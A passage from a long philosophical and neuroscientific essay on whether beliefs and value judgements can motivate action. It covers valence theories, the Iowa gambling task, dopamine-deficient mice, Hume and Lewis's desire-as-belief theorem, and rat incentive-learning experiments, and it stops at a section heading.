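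Two further arguments concern attention and the brain. People stare at a gruesome accident although they find the sight horrible. A command to have less of that experience should make them look away, but it makes sense to attend to something the mind represents as very bad. As for the brain, one would expect to find commands to act in areas that prepare actions or track intentions, but valence signals appear mainly elsewhere, including the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. This last argument is less secure because it relies on a guess about where such general commands would be.

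If Carruthers is right, feelings and explicit utility estimates both represent value, which raises the question of why only feelings should influence action. He thinks valence leads to action indirectly, by influencing a decision, which produces an intention, which leads to action. An explicit estimate could presumably influence a decision too, unless something about the process excludes it.

Carruthers's claim that valence is the common currency of decision-making doesn't rule out explicit estimates motivating people without valence, because he limits the claim to intuitive, non-discursive decisions, in which people imagine the options and respond to each. Explicit estimates belong to discursive decisions, which people make by reasoning in words or other concepts. Carruthers has argued elsewhere that these decisions also rest on valence, but his case against the command theory doesn't depend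 on that view. He says that even in intuitive decisions, people generally choose the option with the highest valence only if it doesn't conflict with goals they already have.

Barlassina and Hayward object with the case of a trainee doctor and an expert who look at the same terrible injury. Both see that it is bad, but only the trainee finds the sight unpleasant. Carruthers replies that both judge the injury to be bad, while only the trainee, who isn't yet used to blood, also has a feeling that represents it as bad. Yet the expert will presumably still treat the wound. Shenhav would say that the expert expects to feel worse if the patient dies or if she does her job badly. That is plausible, but the example doesn't show that she needs such a feeling as well as her judgement to act.

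Carruthers also describes urges that don't depend on valence, so on his account pleasantness and unpleasantness are not the only things that can start an action. When someone sees a bear, the same appraisal triggers both the urge to run and the unpleasantness of fear, and neither has to cause the other. He uses such urges to explain how animals can be motivated to get something they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. Shenhav would explain some of these cases by expected feelings other than enjoyment. For example, a drug user who no longer enjoys the drug may still expect a frustrated craving to feel bad.

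Byrnes's valence signal is closer to wanting than to pleasure, so on his view people can pursue something without enjoying it. When someone drops a useless step in algebra, Byrnes sees negative valence without displeasure, while Shenhav could see a very faint bad feeling. Their theories may predict the same behavior here, since they differ only on whether the signal is felt. Carruthers falls between them because he allows valence to be unconscious. In his example, someone proofreading an article reads the word "island" and suddenly finds herself thinking of a Caribbean holiday. The memory caught her attention because it already had positive valence before she was aware of it.

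### Patients who reason well and choose badly

Some people with brain damage seem to know what they should do but fail to do it. The best-known cases involve damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One patient, known as EVR, had a successful career and a happy marriage until surgeons removed a tumour from this area. Afterwards, his measured intelligence was still superior, but he divorced twice and went bankrupt after a series of foreseeably bad business ventures.

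Antonio Damasio, a neurologist who studied EVR, found that in the laboratory EVR could think of several ways to handle a social problem and predict the consequences of each. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio reports that EVR remarked after one such exercise that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is an emotional signal, based on a state of the body or the brain's representation of one, that experience has linked to an expected outcome. It steers a person away from an option if that outcome is bad and towards it if the outcome is good. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues say that patients like EVR lack such signals, and that knowledge without them doesn't guarantee normal decisions. Greene and Haidt (2002), two psychologists who study moral judgement,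 similarly concluded that the patients keep their abstract social knowledge but are "unable to feel their way through life".

However, the patients' judgement may not be as good as the tests suggest. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 with damage higher up and further to the side, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the volunteers at interpreting non-verbal expressions of emotion. A patient who doesn't notice that his business partner is uneasy may make a foolish deal, even if he could give excellent advice about the same situation on paper, where someone has already picked out the relevant facts. He would then be acting on his judgement, but that judgement would be wrong because he had missed the partner's unease.

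The patient's remark also suggests his problem arose before motivation. He could list the options and their consequences, but he didn't conclude that one of them was best. Carruthers, summarising research on the healthy brain, says this area and its neighbours combine valence with likelihood and effort into an overall expected value. If so, the damage could prevent people from weighing options at all, whether by feeling or by argument. His case would then be a poor test of whether a finished judgement can motivate, because he never reaches one.

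### The Iowa gambling task

A better test needs patients who can say which option is best. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa devised a card game that provides this. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. They don't know how long the game will last. Every card from two of the decks wins $100, but penalties on some cards add up to $1,250 for every ten cards. The other two decks win only $50 a card, with penalties of $250 for every ten. For each card, the average results are

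100 − 125 = −$25 for the $100 decks

50 − 25 = +$25 for the $50 decks

The team reported in 1997 that healthy players began to prefer the $50 decks before they could say which decks were good. They also sweated slightly more before reaching for a bad deck, which the researchers took as a sign of somatic markers. On average, players had a hunch about the decks from about the 50th card and understood them from about the 80th. Patients with ventromedial damage didn't sweat in anticipation and kept choosing badly. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

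The result for healthy players depends on how researchers ask them what they know. The Iowa team had asked general questions, such as what players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave 20 students the same game with more precise questions. After the first 20 cards and every ten after that, the students rated each deck and estimated its winnings, the frequency and size of its losses, and its overall result. Another 20 students answered the original questions. Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far, because the $100 decks pay better early in the game.

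At every stage, most of the students who answered the precise questions knew which decks were best, and their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did. When they chose well, they could nearly always describe the decks accurately enough to explain why. In a later reply, Maia and McClelland (2005) added that by the 50th card at least 80% of the students knew on every measure that the $50 decks were the good ones. The Iowa team found no statistically significant difference in sweating before that point, so the sweating may have been a response to what players already knew.

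The sweating may have signalled risk rather than badness, since the $100 decks are riskier as well as worse. Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the more variable results. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, even though they chose them more often. Bechara and the Damasios replied that a bodily response can mark a good option as well as a bad one. That is possible, but players would then need some further signal to distinguish the two kinds of response.

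This evidence removes a reason for thinking that feelings guide people before knowledge does, but it doesn't show that the students acted on knowledge alone. Maia and McClelland didn't measure bodily responses, and they point out that the same memories could have produced both the answers and the choices, without the conscious belief causing either. Bechara and colleagues reply that their hypothesis was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. They also take the gap between the students' answers and their choices as further evidence that knowing isn't enough. Maia and McClelland's simpler explanation is that someone who isn't sure about the decks has good reason to try the others occasionally.

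The three patients who understood the game and still lost are harder to explain. Maia and McClelland suggest that they had trouble giving up a response that had once paid off. One of the $100 decks gives nine wins in a row before its first penalty, so a player who stays with it gets plenty of practice choosing it and is $900 ahead. The tenth card wins another $100 but costs $1,250, leaving her $250 behind. Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. In an earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients learned to touch one pattern and avoid another, and then the researchers reversed the rewards. Patients with damage in the lower frontal lobes could report that the rewards had changed but didn't change their responses.

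Bechara and colleagues answer that stopping an old response requires an emotional signal to stop. They add that their patients did abandon a bad deck after a loss, but returned to it sooner and more often than healthy players did. Maia and McClelland reply that the damaged area has separate connections to the centres that control bodily responses and to the striatum, which helps to select actions, so an injury could cut both. Researchers have already found that different parts of the amygdala control bodily responses and learned actions. If the same is true of the damaged area, the injury could have caused both the patients' missing sweat responses and their bad choices, without either causing the other.

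On either explanation, a healthy person's belief about which deck is best could lead to the right choice through the brain area that is damaged in the patients. The patients would then keep the belief but lose its effect. The same would happen if the man who wanted candy found the key to the cabinet but an injury kept the discovery from affecting his plans. That wouldn't show that finding a key can't motivate people. The patients wanted to win, but the process by which a belief directs an existing desire seems to have failed. Byrnes's theory also needs that process.

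The patients hadn't lost all feeling or motivation either, since they kept choosing cards and showed bodily responses after wins and losses. Bechara and colleagues say that such patients make better decisions than other people in some tasks, because emotion can mislead. To show that a judgement can't motivate without feeling, researchers would need patients who had no anticipatory feelings but whose connections from belief to action were intact.

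### Mice that starve beside food

Dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, might be part of such a shared connection. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported in the journal *Cell* that they had bred mice whose dopamine neurons couldn't make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they hardly moved and stopped eating and drinking. Without treatment they starved, even with food beside them. Minutes after an injection of L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, they became active and ate more than ordinary mice.

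As far as anyone can tell from their behavior, the mice could still enjoy food. In later experiments in Palmiter's laboratory, they preferred sweetened water to plain water when they drank. They could also learn. Siobhan Robinson and colleagues (2005) gave them caffeine, which made them active without restoring dopamine, and trained them in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. When the researchers later restored dopamine, the mice performed as if they had already learned where the food was.

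These mice seem to have had the knowledge and the pleasure without the motivation. They liked food but didn't go and get it, which at first seems as much a problem for Shenhav as for anyone who thinks that beliefs motivate. He could reply that motivation depends on expected pleasure, and that a mouse without dopamine may enjoy sugar while eating it but feel nothing beforehand. Byrnes can say that the mice no longer gave positive valence to the thought of eating.

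The experiment can't show that explicit judgements are powerless to motivate action, since mice presumably don't make any. The lack of dopamine also affected almost everything the animals did. If every motive needs dopamine to produce action, removing it will stop a motive that comes from reasoning as well as one that comes from hunger. A judgement might motivate a person by causing the release of dopamine, just as the smell of food does. The experiment is good evidence that something must connect what an animal knows with what it does, but it doesn't show what can activate that connection.

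### An artificial pain system

Paul Brand's patients had no brain damage, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Brand, a surgeon, treated people with leprosy in India and Louisiana. Leprosy destroys the nerves that carry pain, and his patients injured their hands and feet without noticing. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, he describes trying to build them a substitute for pain. Sensors in a glove or sock detected dangerous pressure and set off a sound or a light.

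The patients knew what the warnings meant and had seen what happened to people who injured themselves, but they still ignored the signals when they wanted to finish a job. Brand's team then replaced the signals with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. The shock did bother the patients, but they switched the system off before doing something they expected to cause one, and turned it on again afterwards. Brand concluded that a pain system works only if its owner can't control it.

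Shenhav's theory fits the patients' behavior well. They could see from the light that they were in danger, but it produced little feeling, and the distant prospect of a damaged hand moved them less than their wish to finish what they were doing. The shock would feel bad very soon, so they acted to avoid it in the quickest way, which was to flick a switch.

The patients' judgement may still have had some influence. They agreed to wear the device and turned it back on after the job, although nothing hurt while it was off. Shenhav could attribute this to fear of injury or a wish to please their surgeon. A patient who ignored a warning may also have been acting on his judgement, if he thought one more turn of a screwdriver was worth the risk, since a single moment of high pressure often does no visible harm. Brand's account is a surgeon's recollection, not a controlled experiment, and it doesn't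 settle what the patients thought at the time. A researcher would have to ask each patient, as he ignored the warning, whether he believed it would be better to stop. If he said yes and carried on, his judgement was too weak to stop him, but it might have stopped him if he had cared less about finishing the job.

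## The view that a judgement of value can motivate by itself

Brand's leprosy patient might have put down his screwdriver simply because he judged that it would be better to stop. Some philosophers think that such a judgement can move a person without help from any desire he already had. Humeans, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, think instead that every action needs a desire and that beliefs only guide the person towards what he desires.

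"Desire" here covers everything from a craving to a calm wish to do one's duty. A Humean doesn't have to say where a desire came from and could accept one that no reward had produced, so this dispute differs from the one between Byrnes and Skade.

### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. By reason he means the ability to discover truths, either by working out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or by learning what causes what. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what will settle the debt, and without some such purpose the total wouldn't interest him. Similarly, if someone is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one leads to the other can't make him care about either.

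Hume infers that reason can't hold anyone back either. Only an impulse can stop another impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also start an action. So when the woman stays on the sofa, thinking that she ought to be at the gym, any pull she feels towards the gym comes from a second passion (his word for desires and emotions), not from reason.

Hume also argues that passions don't represent anything. A belief can be false because it is a kind of copy of how things are. But anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than being thirsty or over five feet tall does, so it can't conflict with the truth unless a false belief accompanies it. He concludes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. He says the same about preferring what he himself admits is his lesser good, which is much closer to the case of an explicit utility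 estimate. On this view, someone could rank two plans correctly, want the worse one more, and make no mistake in reasoning.

The argument about representation is doubtful, because people are usually angry at somebody about something, and Carruthers thinks that even a pleasant feeling represents how good a thing is. The argument about indifference is better, but it assumes that reason discovers only facts to which a person might be indifferent. An opponent could say that reason also discovers which things are good, and that nobody who sees this is wholly indifferent to it. In the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume denies that reason discovers any such thing, using his premise that reason alone never moves people to act. Morality does move them, he argues, so moral judgements aren't conclusions of reason. The opponent could reply that moral judgements are conclusions of reason and move people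 to act, so reason can move people to act. Both arguments are valid, but each relies on a premise that the other side denies.

Hume still has to explain why people often act calmly, against strong feelings, on what looks like judgement alone. He says some desires are so calm that people know them by their effects and mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, love of life and "the general appetite to good". In a later work, he says that what people ordinarily call reason is itself a general and calm passion that takes a distant view of its object.

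This general appetite brings Hume close to his opponents, because if everyone has a calm desire for whatever is good, anyone who judges a plan to be good will feel some attraction to it. The appetite would work like the innate circuit for sincere judgements that Byrnes has to deny. But elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume treats "good and evil" as other words for pleasure and pain, so he may have meant only a desire for whatever promises pleasure.

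### Direction of fit

The best-known modern argument for Hume's conclusion comes from Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It starts from a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's shopping doesn't match his list, he has bought the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. A belief is like the record because it should fit the world, while a desire is like the list because the person tries to make the world fit it.

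Smith then argues that anyone with a motive has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and that such a state is a desire. He concludes that every motive includes a desire, along with a belief about how to satisfy it.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor of "direction of fit" with a definition. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge and then sees that there isn't, the belief tends to disappear. If she wants there to be milk, seeing that there is none leaves the desire in place and disposes her to buy some.

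Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that Smith's definition is either wrong or circular. A driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles but still believes the road is dry, because she knows about mirages. Her belief would change only if she believed what she saw, and a definition of belief can't rely on belief. Some desires also disappear when, by that definition, they should persist, as when a fair-weather fan stops wanting the 49ers to win once they start losing. These cases count against Smith's definition, but not against the rough difference between a list and a record.

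Philip Pettit, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), thinks that Smith misses the central issue. An opponent can agree that every motive includes a desire and still hold that a judgement produced the desire, or even that the judgement is the desire. The woman on the sofa might judge that going to the gym would be best. New evidence about her health could make her give up this judgement, so it behaves like a belief. It might also dispose her to go, as a desire would. One state could do both without contradiction, because it would have to fit the facts about what is best, while what she does that evening would have to fit the judgement.

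Smith answers that a person can make the judgement without having the desire. A depressed person, for example, may think that exercise would do her good but have no desire to exercise. This is good evidence that the judgement and the desire are different states, but it doesn't show that the judgement can't cause the desire in someone who isn't depressed.

Humeans therefore need the further claim that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Neil Sinhababu (2008) defends this claim in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, along with the claim that action requires desire. On this view, someone who wants to be healthy can reason her way to wanting to go to the gym, but no one can reason their way to a desire from beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good.

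### Desires that come from reasons

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a reason can motivate someone without an earlier desire behind it. He accepted that a desire accompanies every intentional action, but he distinguished desires that come over people, such as hunger, from "motivated desires", which people form because they see a reason. For example, a man who finds his fridge empty forms a desire to go shopping. His wish to eat may lie behind that desire, but Nagel thought that some motivated desires have only a reason behind them. In those cases, saying that the person "wanted to" act just means that the reason moved him.

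Nagel's main example is prudence, as in the earlier example of someone who is too sick to want cake today but orders some for next week. A Humean explains her order by adding a present desire, perhaps to satisfy her future wants. Nagel objected that if she lacked this desire, she would have no reason to prepare for wants she was certain to have. He thought that her reason to eat cake next week already gives her a reason to order it now, because next week is as real a part of her life as today. He also thought that seeing this can be enough to move her.

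Nagel makes a good case that she would have a reason to order the cake even without a present desire to look after her future self. It is harder to show that anyone acts without such a desire. Nearly everybody cares about their own future, so a Humean can say that this standing desire motivates every prudent act.

John McDowell argued in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) that the way a person sees a situation can by itself motivate them to act. Suppose two people notice that a guest at a party is shy, and only one goes over to talk to him. A Humean says that they share a belief and differ in their desires. McDowell would say that the kind person understands something about what it is to be shy that the other has missed. On this view, saying that she "wanted to help" only repeats that what she saw gave her a reason to go over and that she acted on it.

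This fits the experience of kindness, which often feels like noticing something. But McDowell has to say that anyone who isn't motivated doesn't see the situation in quite the same way. Unless he can find out how people see it without looking at what they do, no example could count against his view. Byrnes's claim that people act exactly when a thought has positive valence has the same weakness.

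T. M. Scanlon questioned whether desires, as Humeans imagine them, explain much. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he used Warren Quinn's example of a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, but not in order to hear anything. The urge may explain his movements, but it gives him no reason to make them. Ordinary desires are different because they include a sense that something counts in favour of acting. A thirsty person has a dry throat, believes that a drink would relieve it, and takes this as a reason to drink. Scanlon held that a rational person who judges that she has a conclusive reason to do something normally forms an intention to do it, and that her judgement is enough to explain the intention.

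Scanlon still gave desire a role in directing attention. Someone may keep looking at advertisements for new computers even though he thinks he has no good reason to replace his own. The woman on the sofa may similarly keep thinking about the comforts of staying in, whatever she has concluded about the gym. On Scanlon's view, her conclusion can therefore motivate her even if she stays home.

Everyday explanations seem to favour Nagel and Scanlon. People say "she returned the wallet because she believed it was the right thing to do" without mentioning any desire. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, argues that Humeans rule out some of these ordinary explanations and so take on the burden of proof. However, everyday explanations leave out obvious desires. "He took an umbrella because he thought it would rain" doesn't mention that he wanted to stay dry, but we don't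 conclude that his belief about the rain motivated him by itself.

### Lewis's theorem

David Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999), tried to refute one version of the anti-Humean view mathematically. In his opening example, your department must appoint one of two philosophers. Neiss is your old friend, friendly and sensible. Meane is the opposite, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against your inclinations, because you believe that his appointment would be good. Lewis answers that you also desired to hire the best candidate. This desire was "cold", in that you felt no enthusiasm, but it still moved you.

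Lewis then considers an opponent who thinks that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let A be a statement such as "Neiss gets the job". Let V(A) be how much she desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P stand for probability by her lights. The opponent's thesis, which Lewis calls desire-as-belief, is

V(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis also assumes that learning that A is true doesn't change V(A). In the decision theory he used, V(A) is an average of the values of all the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Finding out that Neiss has the job should not change these weights, because they are already calculated on the assumption that A is true.

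Suppose she does find out. Before, her desire was equal to P(A is good). Afterwards, it is equal to P(A is good | A), the probability that A is good given that A is true. If her desire hasn't changed, these are equal:

P(A is good | A) = P(A is good)

In other words, learning whether Neiss gets the job must not change how likely she thinks it is that his getting it would be good. Lewis points out in *Desire as Belief II* (1996) that ordinary learning can destroy this independence.

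Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show this with someone who learns that either A is true or A is good. Suppose she at first thinks the four combinations of A being true or false and good or not good are equally likely. She asks a colleague who knows both answers whether A is true or good or both, and he says yes. That rules out the combination in which A is neither, and the other three remain equally likely.

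| Combination | Before | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neiss gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss gets the job, and this isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss doesn't get it, but it would be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss doesn't get it, and it wouldn't be good if he did | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the answer, the probability that his appointment would be good is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Among the cases in which he gets the job, it is also 1/2, because these cases divide equally. So the statements are independent. After the answer, the overall probability is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, but among the cases in which he gets the job it is still 1/2.

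According to desire-as-belief, her desire for his appointment is now 2/3. If she then learned that he had got the job, her desire would fall to 1/2, although learning this was supposed to leave it unchanged. The same conflict arises for any starting probabilities unless she is already certain about one of the statements. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that a looser match between desire and belief doesn't help much, because the gap can be large enough to rule out near-equality or simple proportionality too.

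The theorem is about whether desire and belief could be the same thing, or at least always have the same strength. It leaves open whether beliefs cause desires. Her belief that Neiss would be a good choice could produce a desire for his appointment that was weaker than the belief, or that lagged behind it when the evidence changed, without contradicting Lewis's proof.

It also concerns only perfectly rational people. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean could accept desire-as-belief as a standard of rationality while holding that actual people need a separate desire. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggest that an opponent of Hume could similarly say that the refutation applies only to "hyper-idealised" agents.

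### Ways around the theorem

Huw Price, in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989), proposed equating the desire for A with the probability that A is good given that A is true. In the example, this probability stays at 1/2, so the contradiction disappears. The drawback is that after the colleague's answer, she thinks it 2/3 likely that the appointment would be good but desires it only to degree 1/2. A Humean can also redescribe the proposal as a single fixed desire for goodness, much like Hume's general appetite, guided by ordinary beliefs about what would come with it.

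Hájek and Pettit treat the meaning of "good" as dependent on who is judging and what she believes at the time. On one such theory, "Neiss's appointment would be good" means "I approve of it". When the colleague answers, her attitudes may change, and then the sentence expresses a different claim. Lewis's proof fails because it works only if the sentence expresses the same claim throughout. But if "good" works like this, someone who calls the appointment good doesn't contradict someone who calls it bad, since each is reporting their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit reply that people can still usefully argue if they assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude then suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

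In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) model a possible world as having a factual part, such as who gets the job, and an evaluative part, which settles what is good. The two parts are independent, and learning a fact never changes beliefs about value. Desire-as-belief and Lewis's assumption then both hold for purely factual statements. The colleague's answer isn't purely factual, so the model doesn't cover it. The independence assumption is restrictive, because people often seem to learn about value from facts, as when someone lives alone for a year and decides that solitude is worse than she had thought. Bradley and List accept that facts and values may not always be separable, and say that where they aren't, there is no reason to expect desires to stay the same when people learn new facts.

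Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's assumption altogether. In the decision theory he used, the desirability of a statement usually measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Suppose someone thinks she has an even chance of winning a fellowship, and the news would be worth 10 if good and −10 if bad. Then she hears that her chance is 90%. Good news is now worth only 2, because she half expects it already, and bad news is worth −18. The difference is still 20, and the average is still

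0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−18) = 0

Once someone is certain of winning, hearing again that she has won is worth nothing to her. So learning that A is true does change A's desirability, and the proof fails. Someone who believes in objective value may find it odd that a thing becomes less desirable as it becomes more likely. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, while the ranking of possible worlds stays the same.

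They still reject simple desire-as-belief, but for a different reason. Two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so your desire to save her should be close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable, so your desire to save both should be close to 2. But simple desire-as-belief equates desire with a probability, which cannot be greater than 1.

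The obvious repair is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, says that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. If she thinks a plan is equally likely to have a goodness of 4 or 10, her desire for it should be

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

This number is an explicit utility estimate. Broome holds that his thesis is consistent with decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson agree, provided that the meaning of "good to degree 10" can shift as the person's beliefs change. But Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept the thesis. A match between the person's desire and her estimate doesn't show whether the estimate produced the desire or whether she called the outcomes good because she already wanted them.

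Alex Gregory argues in *Desire as Belief* (2021) that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. A strong desire can then be a belief in a strong reason rather than a confident belief that something is good, so Lewis's equation doesn't describe it. Gregory has to explain how babies and animals can want things when they presumably have no concept of a reason, and why people crave things they think they have no reason to have.

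Gregory also has to explain why people sometimes seem to act without wanting to, as when someone says "I don't want to get up" but gets up anyway. He argues in *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* that such remarks are a poor guide to what people desire. "I don't want to get up" usually means "I want to stay in bed", and a person can want that while also wanting to get up.

### Moral judgement after brain damage

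If judgements of value necessarily motivated people, nobody could sincerely judge an action right and feel no inclination to do it. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and neuroscientist, argued in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003) that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex do this. They answer questions about moral problems normally, yet often fail to act on what they say.

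Roskies relied on skin responses as well as bad behavior, because someone who behaves badly may still have a moral motive that is outweighed by a stronger one. Healthy people sweat slightly when they see emotionally charged pictures, but the patients don't. She took this as a sign that they had no moral motive at all. In her view, the injury had cut the connections through which moral beliefs motivate healthy people, but had left the beliefs in place.

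Smith holds a weaker thesis, that a person who judges an action right will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. The patients don't refute this if their injury has made them irrational. Roskies found it too easy to defend, because unless Smith can define irrationality without mentioning the missing motive, he can call anyone who lacks the motive irrational.

Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that the same evidence gives reason to doubt that the patients hold the moral beliefs they express. People normally judge what others believe partly by what they do. If a man says lying is wrong but lies freely and without discomfort, one might conclude that he doesn't believe it. Roskies answered that the patients had moral beliefs before their injuries and still use moral words correctly and reason with them, so the simplest explanation is that they kept the beliefs. Her answer is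 persuasive, at least for beliefs about what is right in general. Cholbi's reply would also make the thesis very hard to test if a missing motive always counted as evidence of a missing belief.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) objected that the tests examined the wrong judgements. The patients had mostly said what a person in a story should do, whereas the thesis is about someone who judges, in the middle of a situation, that she herself ought to do something now. EVR, who could list his options but not settle on one, may never have reached such judgements. Skin responses are also an uncertain measure of motivation. When Damasio's team recorded them in 1990, the patients did not respond when they only looked at the pictures, but did respond when the researchers asked them to describe what they saw.

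Kennett and Fine's objection is more useful because researchers could act on it by asking patients, at the moment of choice, what they think they ought to do. If a patient gave a clear answer but showed no inclination to follow it, that would be strong evidence for Roskies's view. But it would show only that judgements don't always motivate. A judgement might still motivate a healthy person without the help of an earlier desire.

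### Acting on a utility estimate

Suppose the woman on the sofa calculates that going to the gym has the highest expected utility, and gets up. A Humean would say that she already desired something she had counted in the calculation, such as health, or that she had a cold desire to do whatever scored best. On this view, the result would not have interested her without some such desire.

Nagel and Scanlon would say that her response depends on what she took the number to mean. If it was only a count of odd-buttoned shirts, they would expect her to stay where she was. If she judged that she had most reason to go, they think this judgement could make her want to go. On their view, the estimate matters because it supports that judgement.

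"Expected utility" can also refer to her own preferences. Hájek and Pettit note that an option is rational, in the decision theorist's sense, if it maximises the agent's expected utility by her own probabilities. If she means this, her estimate is a belief about what would best satisfy desires she already has, and a Humean can easily accept that such a belief moves her.

Neither side has to agree with Byrnes about reward. Hume thought that some desires were instincts "originally implanted in our natures", and that resentment can make a man want his enemy punished with no thought of his own pleasure or advantage. If the general appetite to good is also inborn, a utility estimate could motivate people through it, and Hume would still be right that the estimate needed a desire. Nagel could accept that children learn to recognise reasons only through years of praise, comfort and pain, but he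 would add that a reason can then move them even when it has nothing to do with those rewards.

Deciding between Hume and Nagel requires knowing whether the woman had a relevant desire before she reached her conclusion. A Humean can always suggest that she had one too calm to notice, but a desire that existed beforehand should have had other effects. If she already wanted to do whatever had the highest expected utility, she should have been curious about which option that was, and disappointed to learn that she had miscalculated last week. If she showed no such signs until she judged that she had most reason to go, it would be more plausible that the judgement created the desire.

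## Whether knowledge can change motivation before experience does

Nobody can reconstruct everything the woman on the sofa has ever wanted or enjoyed, so it is hard to tell whether her conclusion about the gym created a desire or drew on an old one. Rats are easier to study because researchers control nearly everything a laboratory rat eats and drinks. If motivation always needs past reward, a rat that knows how to get something its body has begun to need shouldn't seek it until it has learned from experience that the thing is good. Two of the best-known experiments on this had opposite results.

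### Thirsty rats and sugar water

In the late 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them press and pull again. Neither action now produced anything, so the rats couldn't learn about the rewards during the test. Sugar water is more useful to a thirsty animal than dry pellets, but rats whose lever had earned sugar water pressed it no more often than rats whose lever had earned pellets.

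Other rats had drunk sugar water while thirsty, in sessions without the lever or chain. These rats did press more for sugar water, whether the sessions came before or after training. Drinking plain water while thirsty did not have this effect. Dickinson and Dawson called the process incentive learning, which means learning how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state.

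In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) ran two experiments on rats that stopped being thirsty, with 16 rats in each. The first used a lemon-flavoured carbohydrate solution and the second a bitter sugar solution. Half of the rats first drank the solution while thirsty, and half drank it after having as much water as they liked. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. Before the test, the researchers gave half of each group free access to water. They then tested all the rats with the lever disconnected. The table gives presses in the test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

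| First drank the solution | Tested thirsty | Tested not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| While not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less only if they had already drunk the solution while not thirsty. Those without this experience pressed the most, at 107%, despite having little need of the drink, but they did not differ reliably from the thirsty rats. When the lever worked again, the rats that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones did. So the drink was less rewarding to them once they tasted it, even though those without the earlier experience hadn't pressed less beforehand.

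Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, tested the opposite shift with seven rats in each of four groups and found the same pattern. Rats that became thirsty after training pressed more only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty.

The rats did use their knowledge of what each action produced. Lopez and colleagues also trained 36 rats to earn one drink with a lever and another with a chain. Each rat had previously tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that produced the drink they had tried in that state. Once the rats had learned a drink's value from experience, they could apply it to the action that produced the drink without further practice.

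Incentive learning isn't always necessary. Rats that drank very dilute sugar water didn't need experience of drinking it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that the solution tasted like ordinary water, which the rats had drunk while thirsty all their lives. A value can therefore carry over to something similar, so experimenters have to use unfamiliar outcomes to show that a rat hasn't yet learned their value.

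### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

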